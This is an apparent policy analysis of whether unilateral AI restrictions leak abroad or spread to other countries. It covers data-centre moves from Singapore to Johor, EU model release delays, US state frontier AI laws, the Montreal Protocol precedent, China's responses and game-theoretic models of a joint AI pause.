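A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory emits it, but the danger of a training run depends on who carries it out, how well they test the model and whether they can keep spies from stealing it. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) discusses permits for compute but accepts that "compute is not harm", which limits the comparison with carbon.

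The example also assumes that risk rises in proportion to training. If only the largest runs are dangerous, 60 units might be nearly harmless when split among a dozen small developers but not when used by one. The foreign training could also achieve less than it used to. In Gan's model of the race, a follower that has been copying the leader slows down once the leader stops.

Leakage, where restricted AI activity moves to other places, matters much less to a state worried about a local harm such as strain on its grid. However, the places that take in that activity then bear the strain.

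### Where Singapore's data centres went

Johor had 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021, according to JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025). By mid-2025 it had 487 megawatts in operation (DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025)), and in the first half of 2026 it reached 1,110 megawatts, with another 602 under construction (BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026)). These figures come from different property and research firms, which may not count capacity in the same way, but capacity clearly rose over the period.

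AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from Singapore's 2019–2022 moratorium at US$35 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba were among the investors.

Singapore still rations new data centre capacity. It awarded 80 megawatts in 2023 and another 200 in August 2026, when it chose four operators' proposals over more than 16 others (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*). The credit rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor.

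But leakage can't explain the whole Johor boom. Almost all of the capacity opened after the moratorium ended. Some of it probably came from decisions companies made while Singapore was closed, since a data centre takes time to plan and build, and some came from the later rationing. Johor also had cheaper land and power, and demand for computing soared everywhere after 2022. Singapore had roughly 1,000 megawatts in operation in mid-2025. It would have had to double that to fit in what Johor has built, which seems unlikely on a crowded island even with no limits. Calculating a leakage rate would require an estimate of what Singapore would have built without its restrictions, which the capacity figures don't provide.

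The type of restriction probably matters too. The Swiss consultancy INFRAS studied whether the price of carbon permits would drive AI data centres to countries with dirtier electricity, and found that significant leakage is unlikely at present. It warned that leakage could grow if data centres elsewhere had spare capacity. A company can absorb a higher electricity price, but if a government refuses it permission to build a data centre, it has to build elsewhere or drop the project.

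Johor has since tightened its own rules. Residents protested, and late in 2025 the state banned two categories of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres of water a day. New projects must also show where their electricity will come from. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that investors were now asking more about Thailand, so demand may move again.

Johor's experience is mildly reassuring about local harms. A place that accepts activity restricted elsewhere also gets the problems that come with it, and its residents can demand limits of their own. This kind of correction would be much less reliable for loss of control over AI, because a government might not notice the harm until it was too late to tighten the rules.

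### Moving a training run without moving the company

Training is easier to move than most computing because no customer is waiting for an instant reply. DC Byte expects Singapore to keep work that needs fast connections, such as financial services, while energy-intensive training clusters may continue to move to its neighbours.

The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use advanced chips that American export controls kept out of China. This shows that a leading developer can train in one country and keep its headquarters in another. It isn't leakage from a unilateral restriction, though, because the companies were avoiding a foreign government's restriction rather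 than their own government's.

A law that applies only inside a country's borders would be easy to escape. An American law that capped training runs on American soil, for instance, might lead companies to move them to data centres in the Gulf or Malaysia. A law that capped what American companies may train anywhere would be harder to avoid, but officials would need to know what those companies were doing in data centres abroad.

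Export controls can also reduce leakage. The hardware export ban in Sanders's data-centre bill would make it harder for companies to build abroad the data centres they could no longer build at home.

### Could a frontier company leave?

A frontier AI company probably couldn't leave the United States if the president wanted to keep it there, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. It would need to take its chips, money, staff and model weights. Moving chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them, so the president could block it under existing export rules without a vote in Congress. The president also wouldn't need a vote to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to freeze assets and stop transactions with foreigners in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat"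 from abroad.

Secrecy wouldn't help much either. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would have to move millions. If it abandoned its chips and started again abroad, it would need new ones from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software, and it would lose access to American banks and investors.

This argument is convincing for a sudden departure by an established company, but less so for slower changes. A company could build each new data centre abroad, though Redwood Research expects the government to resist that too. Researchers can also leave one by one. Redwood Research thinks their knowledge alone would not be enough to compete with the companies they left, but a group of senior researchers with a rich backer might narrow the gap over a few years.

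The argument also depends on American power. Britain and France have no comparable control over chips or international payments, so a company could leave them more easily. The president's support for a ban matters too. If Congress imposed one over a president's objections, that president might not try very hard to stop companies from escaping it.

Some companies have threatened to leave strict jurisdictions. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and the company later opened an office in Dublin. In 2025 the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, reportedly in part because of American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

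Two anecdotes don't show how often AI companies and researchers relocate. Measuring that would require comparing how many left strict places with how many left permissive ones over the same period, and separating the effect of regulation from the effects of taxes, salaries and access to investors. Without that comparison, claims that AI rules drive talent away, or that they don't, deserve little confidence.

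### Products that reach Europe late

The evidence on product releases is much better. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these models, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7 per cent.

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Figueiredo (2026) notes in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers were cautious about this last result. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, before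 the Commission could enforce them.

The most capable models usually arrived on time in Britain and the EU. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could still use that model through its programming interface from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

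Consumer products have sometimes taken longer. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that the chatbots in Meta's messaging apps reached the EU 18 months after the United States, and that Google's AI summaries of search results arrived nine months late and at first in only eight member states.

A company may also have its own reasons for delaying a product. In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to give rival assistants the same access to its devices. Apple said this access would expose users' private data, and that the European Commission had rejected a plan to phase in a safer arrangement over 18 months.

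The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that nothing in the law prevented Apple from launching new products. In ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he described the plan as a request for an 18-month exemption. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that by October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought Apple was using the delay to put pressure on the Commission, and expected the delay to last at least another five months. A count of missing products can therefore include products withheld as a bargaining tactic as well as those held back by legal obstacles.

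The country that makes a model can also cut off access to it in countries that would permit it. GovAI reports that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and restricted access to its Mythos model. It suggests that American security concerns may now limit Europe's access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

None of these delays prevented a company from training a model, so they offer almost no protection against loss of control.

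### Why open weights cross every border

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, copy and share them. The developer can't recall the copies, and a skilled user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the licence denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the model. A company with lawyers would probably comply, but a licence can't stop somebody from bringing a copy into the EU.

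If a state's companies hold back a dangerous ability, the benefit lasts only until an open model has it too. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, makes this point about companies that keep their weights private, and notes that AI agents' success rate on one set of hacking tasks rose from 5 to 96 per cent in about two years. Europe depends heavily on open models from American and Chinese developers but has little influence over them.

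Tight limits on access can make this dependence worse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that most countries cannot train or host frontier models, so if Western governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to unofficial tools and to providers outside Western rules. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but it's plausible for businesses that only want a cheap, working model.

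A state still has some control over the use of open-weight models inside its borders. The largest models need a cluster of expensive chips to run, so a government could forbid cloud companies and large businesses to host them. It would have much more trouble stopping someone from running a small model on a laptop.

### Three state laws in one American market

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, although companies, workers and data can move freely between the three states. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

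| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the others, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

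New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, so the law may influence companies more through publicity than through fines.

These laws differ mainly in how fast and how thoroughly companies must report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that states and countries also disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have often delayed legislation. If two laws define an "incident" differently, a company may have to report an event in New York but not in California.

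The three laws are a weak test of leakage. None of them stops a company from training a model, so companies have little to escape. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin would still have customers in all three states, and would have to give up a large part of the American market to avoid their rules entirely. If no developer moves, that will be some evidence that reporting duties are tolerable, but little evidence of how companies would respond to a ban.

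Local limits on data centres are a better test, because a developer who can't build in one county can apply to the next. Voters approved dozens of these limits only in November 2026, so it is too early to know where the refused projects will go.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

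President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado's law became the test case, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The order itself could not repeal any state law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt since then, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC believes neither a president nor a federal agency can erase these laws. Congress can do so by passing its own law, so the outcome depends more on votes there than on presidential orders.

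In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

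The draft federal override would have required audits twice a year, more often than the yearly audits Illinois adopted the next month, so a federal override doesn't always mean weaker rules for frontier companies. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups objected to it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The override has since lost support. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, including Trahan's own revised bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none of them would override stronger state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

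No world legislature can overrule a sovereign country's laws, such as a British ban on superintelligence, so pressure on a strict country has to come through trade, investment and diplomacy.

### The pressure to loosen

A government that restricts AI may fear giving its rivals an advantage. If it loosens its rules, its rivals have more reason to loosen theirs. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this leaves every country less safe. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

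JD Vance gave a well-known version of that belief at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Abiri thinks it rests on three mistaken assumptions:

- Deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI abilities spread too fast, and notes that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
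- Regulation slows innovation badly. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Much of the supporting research is about environmental rules, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
- A faster country is a safer one. Abiri answers that weak oversight leaves it more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to bioweapons, and eventually to systems that nobody can control.

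The first answer, that rivals catch up within a year, is the most useful against the pressure to deregulate, because a country gains little by dropping its safeguards for such a short lead. But if rivals catch up that quickly, a leading state that pauses AI development would also soon lose its lead.

The second answer works for moderate rules but not for bans. A car maker can meet an emissions standard by designing a better engine, and an AI company can meet a testing requirement by running tests, but innovation doesn't help a company comply with a law that forbids its product.

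Lobbyists and think tanks often argue the opposite. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that compliance takes engineers and money away from Western companies, while Chinese rivals face "no comparable burden at home". Compliance certainly takes resources, but China's political tests for chatbots are also a burden, so the claim about China is hard to accept as stated.

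The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems is the best available example of a strict jurisdiction loosening its restrictions. According to the newsletter AI Central, negotiators agreed to the postponement on 7 May 2026 after six months of work, and the deal had nearly collapsed a week earlier over AI in industrial products.

Competition with the United States and China probably contributed to the delay, given how much European leaders worry about falling behind. But competition can't fully explain it, because the technical standards really were late and lawmakers tightened other parts of the Act. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence for Abiri's account.

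Governments might resist the pressure better if they knew which threats to believe. If Redwood Research is right, an American frontier company that threatens to leave the country is bluffing. A European government has more reason to worry that a foreign company will withhold a product, because companies have repeatedly done so.

### The case for letting states experiment

Governments can also learn from one another when their rules or enforcement differ. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the companies in the GovAI study delayed or withheld fewer models in Britain. The researchers think this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, the EU could get some models sooner just by publishing clearer guidance, without reducing Europeans' protection.

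American states could provide similar evidence. In a few years, researchers may be able to see whether New York's 72-hour deadline produces earlier warnings than California's 15-day deadline or only hastier reports, and whether auditors in Illinois find problems that companies' own frameworks missed. The June draft in Congress could have ended these comparisons early, because a three-year override beginning in 2027 would have run past the first Illinois audits in 2028.

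The comparison will be difficult, though, because the same few companies fall under all three laws. If OpenAI adopts one safety procedure to satisfy every state, nobody will be able to tell which law caused the change.

The American judge Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for this kind of learning in 1932, when he wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That is true of strict rules. If the Illinois audits turn out to be useless, companies will have wasted some money. But when a state lets companies build systems they may be unable to control, its neighbours share the risk.

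## Does one state's restriction lead others to follow?

When one country restricts a technology, others sometimes follow, but rarely because of its example alone. A restriction can spread through companies that sell in the first country's market, legislatures that copy its law, or rivals that take its sacrifice as a sign of good faith. AI testing and reporting requirements have begun to spread in the first two ways. No state has adopted a limit on how powerful a model may be, so there is no such limit for others to follow. China has agreed to discuss superintelligence with the United States but suspects that American calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back.

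### When companies carry a rule abroad

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies spread EU rules to other countries. A company follows a European rule everywhere if it can't afford to leave the European market and a separate European version would cost more than obeying the rule worldwide. Apple, for example, put USB-C sockets in its new iPhones worldwide in 2023, although only the EU had ordered the change.

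AI developers usually train a frontier model once for the whole world, so testing rules can spread in this way. If the EU's AI Act makes a company test whether a model can help build weapons before the company sells it in Paris, customers in Chicago get a tested model too. Rules about what a chatbot may write or draw spread less easily, because a company can filter the chatbot's answers by country.

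In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are some evidence of a Brussels effect, but several signatories had published their own safety frameworks before the Act became law, so the code partly describes what they were already doing. Companies can also treat Europe separately, as Meta did when it withheld Llama 4's licence from Europeans.

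A ban on superintelligence would spread much less easily through companies. The EU would have to bar foreign developers from selling anything in Europe if they trained a forbidden model anywhere. A company that earned a fifth of its profits in Europe would then weigh those profits against what it expected to earn from superintelligence. It would give up the European market if it believed that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

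### When legislatures copy a law

Lawmakers often borrow from laws that another legislature has already drafted and defended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely, and Illinois adopted similar duties the following July. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in placing extra duties on high-impact uses of AI. But it omits the part of the EU law closest to a ban, the list of forbidden practices.

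Lawmakers can also borrow a detail from another law and use it for a much stricter measure. The threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, 10^25 operations, may come from the AI Act, but round numbers like this are common in AI policy, so the match could be a coincidence.

Other states would have less reason to copy a superintelligence ban because it would be hard to show that the ban worked. If Britain passed one and nobody built superintelligence there for five years, supporters might credit the ban, but Britain probably couldn't have built it anyway. Foreign legislators could learn from the ban's wording and any effects on ordinary AI companies, but not much about whether it had made anyone safer.

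### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

The restriction of CFCs is the best precedent for a national restriction that grew into a worldwide one. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted similar bans around the same time. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later strengthened the protocol to require a full phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

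The European Community did not follow the early bans, and in 1980 it chose a smaller cut in sprays and a cap on production capacity. When negotiations began, each side proposed something close to its own policy. The countries that had banned sprays wanted everyone to ban them, while the Europeans wanted a production cap.

Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Before countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, DuPont came to support international limits, and members of the US Congress threatened to restrict imports from countries that did not act. The treaty then gave other countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside it, and developing countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members added a fund to help pay for substitutes, and China and India joined over the next two years.

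The United States had reason to join the Montreal Protocol even if nobody followed. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. Few governments think the benefits of halting AI alone would exceed the costs by so much.

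Acting early also put the United States at a disadvantage. The protocol measured cuts from each country's 1986 level, so the United States got no credit for the sprays it had already given up. European countries could make much of their required cut in sprays, where substitutes were cheap, while the United States had to make its cut in refrigeration and foam.

### How cutting first can backfire

The economist Michael Hoel studied this kind of problem in *Global environmental problems* (1991). He considered a country that cuts pollution by more than its own interest requires, perhaps to set a good example. His argument runs as follows:

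1. Each country cuts pollution until one more unit would cost it more than it gains. It ignores the benefit to others.
2. One country then makes an extra cut.
3. With less pollution in the air, another cut is worth less to its neighbour, which relaxes its own efforts. Total pollution still falls, but by less than the extra cut.
4. The two countries negotiate. The neighbour is now better off without a deal than before, so it demands better terms.
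5. The first mover is worse off without a deal, so it has a weaker hand. The two may settle on an outcome with more pollution than if it had waited.

Suppose, for example, that each country gains 12Q − Q²/2 from a total cut of Q units and loses q²/2 by making its own cut of q units.

| | First mover's cut | Neighbour's cut | Total cut | First mover's net gain | Neighbour's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
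| Each follows its own interest | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| One country cuts 6 by itself | 6 | 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 63 |
| An equal deal | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

Starting from the first row, both countries would accept the equal deal. After one country cuts alone, the neighbour already has 63 and would refuse that deal. If the talks fail, the total cut is 9 instead of 9.6. The first mover could save the talks by cutting about 6.2 units while the neighbour cuts 3.5, but it would then bear most of the cost. If no negotiation was ever going to happen, cutting first still reduces pollution, because it raises the total cut from 8 to 9.

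According to Brandt's *Unilateral actions* (2003), Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmentalists to push their government into cutting emissions alone. Trade complicates how other states respond. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) distinguishes the kind of free riding Hoel describes from leakage and from the effects of changes in income.

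Hoel's third step may not apply to AI. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, when one state pauses, the other becomes more willing to pause, because its own racing is then the main remaining danger.

The bargaining problem is harder to avoid. If China would accept limits on its own AI in return for American limits, a United States that had already banned superintelligence would have less to offer. It could keep some bargaining power by making the ban temporary and staying visibly able to resume development.

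### Can a costly first step win trust?

Brandt agrees with Hoel that setting an example isn't enough to make other countries follow, but argues that a first step can lead them to follow if it gives them new information. Suppose one country has learned that cutting pollution is cheaper than everyone thought, and that costs are similar elsewhere. Other countries can't check its claim, and they know it would like them to cut more. But if the country makes a large cut that only makes sense if the claim is true, the others have a reason to believe it and cut more themselves.

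In later work, Brandt (2013) applies this reasoning to the damage from pollution. When one country makes a credible early cut, others infer that the damage is serious and cut more, so total emissions fall. This version is closer to the AI case, because the leading developers see their most capable models before anyone else. If they stopped while they were ahead and had a lot to lose, China might conclude that they had seen something frightening.

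A rival would learn much about the danger of AI from another state's halt only if the halt were hard to explain in any other way. A government might pause because of an election or because its companies were short of electricity.

Brandt also warns of a "curse" on first movers, because the country most likely to go first is the one that most overestimates the chance that others will follow. For example, five governments considering a lone pause might estimate the chance of a rival following at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, when the true chance is 30 per cent. If a pause makes sense only above 45 per cent, the only government to pause is the one that estimated 50 per cent, which overestimated the most.

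In nuclear arms control, one state's restriction has sometimes led its rival to follow and sometimes not. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries were hardly enemies by then, which suggests that a first step works best when the rival already has some confidence in it.

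### How China has responded

Chinese officials have taken American talk of slowing down as a sign of hostility more than of fear, partly because it came with calls for restrictions on China. Amodei's September essay on pacing AI also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

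Chinese officials can worry about AI and still reject an American plan for it. Two days after the essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

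Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times saw little difference between American companies that want a slowdown and American officials who oppose one. In Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A state newspaper tends to choose experts who support the official line, so their comments are better evidence of that line than of what Chinese researchers think. But Ma's complaint is that American companies keep running, and a real American halt would address that in a way an essay can't.

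The two governments have cooperated on smaller things. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. China still called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

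In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing AI and a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits what either country may develop, though an alert channel would be useful to any later agreement that set such limits.

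On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the country would join a worldwide, verifiable pause. Spokeswoman Mao Ning did not say yes or no, and called for talks at the United Nations and other forums (Yicai, *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？*, 2026). She also said governments must promptly improve measures to prevent AI from getting out of control (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026).

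Mao was answering a company executive whose president, Donald Trump, opposes a slowdown. The Trump administration has not publicly offered to pause if China does, so nobody knows how China would respond to such an offer.

### Four plans for bringing others in

Supporters of restrictions disagree about who should move first and what would persuade the rest.

| Plan | Who acts first | What would bring others in | Main weakness |
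|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | The United States | Diplomacy and export controls after the ban | Gives up an American concession before talks begin |
| British lawmakers' letter | Britain | A coalition built through the G20 | Britain can't offer to stop much frontier development |
| Amodei's conditional pause | Nobody until China joins | The promise of a joint halt | May never start |
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | The United States and China together | Access to chips, backed by sanctions | Needs both rivals' consent at the outset |

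Under the Sanders–Casar bill, American diplomats could ask other countries to accept a ban that American companies already obeyed, which would answer the suspicion that the United States wants only its rivals to stop. But Hoel's objection applies most strongly to this plan. Washington would still have export controls to bargain with, although China regards them as part of the problem.

According to Stan, the British letter relies on the G20 presidency in 2027 and a "coalition of the willing". Britain has less to bargain with than the United States, but the presidency lets it raise the subject with American and Chinese leaders. A coalition of twenty countries without frontier laboratories or chip factories could stop very little, but one that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could restrict the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

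Burnham, who rejected the ban, is already planning to use the presidency to promote his four principles. These could make a later treaty easier to negotiate, or they could give governments an easy way to appear to be acting while doing little.

Amodei opposes a pause by the United States alone. On 6 December he said the world should accept a truly global, verifiable pause if it included China. He called the chances "very low" but added, "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Such a condition protects American bargaining power, but China can learn little from it about American fears, because a country gives up almost nothing by offering a pause it doesn't expect to happen.

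Amodei thinks a different kind of slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would adopt controls, including export measures that constrain China, and China would limit its own AI because AI threatens the Communist Party. Neither side would need to trust the other, but the export measures may make Chinese leaders less willing to slow down. Anthropic, on its own, waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Because the wait is so short, it gives competitors little advantage but is also a weak signal.

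The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to be lethal, wrote the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

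To enforce the limits, governments would track new chips and bring existing ones into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside those buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty would reward members and deny outsiders something they need. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions. The drafters estimate that a US–Chinese pact without worldwide enforcement would last only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

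Denying chips would put much more pressure on a country like Brazil than on China, which makes some of its own and is supposed to help run the system. The plan therefore has a good way to pressure smaller holdouts, but it depends on the United States and China agreeing first. By its own account, it would also give up the American lead and might expose secrets during inspections.

Some supporters of a ban expect other governments to join once they understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument, and says that members may need to use military force against a country that insists on building superintelligence. If every leader believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, enforcement would be fairly easy. But the page adds that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power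 and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most leaders today probably see better odds than that, so supporters of a treaty would first have to persuade them of the danger.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

Even if the United States and China agreed to pause together, each would be tempted to restart in secret. Gan finds that this temptation grows as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips while their models stay frozen, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and takes less time to catch up.

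In Gan's example, each country values a joint pause at 2.5, an open race at 1 and undetected cheating at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other resumes work and both return to the open race. Cheating is no longer attractive once the chance of being caught is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32 per cent.

Better monitoring raises the chance of finding a secret project but costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. At that spending limit, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project, so the agreement fails if the follower could catch up in less time. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it, and inspectors need only about 3.4 months for the same chance.

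| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Does the agreement hold? | Does it hold if monitoring costs half as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | Yes | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | No | Yes |

The exact limit is 18.9 months at the normal monitoring cost and 31.8 months at half that cost. The second limit is less restrictive than it looks because the example assumes a planned pause of 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheat would not have time to catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much as normal, the agreement can't start at all.

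Gan also tests other changes:

- If both countries do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement holds for 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.
- If a country needs two months to restart after discovering a cheat, the limit falls to 10.9 months.
- If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit is also 10.9 months.
- If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, the agreement never holds at the normal monitoring cost.

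Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is much longer than any of Gan's limits, so the plan would need far cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute.

The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. They also depend on the assumption that overtaking the other country's frozen models is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

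Fear of an open race can also weaken an agreement. Gan's simulation puts the risk of catastrophe in such a race at 80 per cent, twice the 40 per cent assumed in the example. At that level, a leader that caught China cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so China could cheat without expecting a response. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

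Negotiators could slow the decline in catch-up time that Gan describes by limiting the growth of compute as well as the training of new models. If neither country added chips, a secret project would take as long to catch up in the third year as on the first day. Such a treaty would need to restrict new data centres. ControlAI opposes that restriction for one country alone but would accept it in an agreement with enough members.
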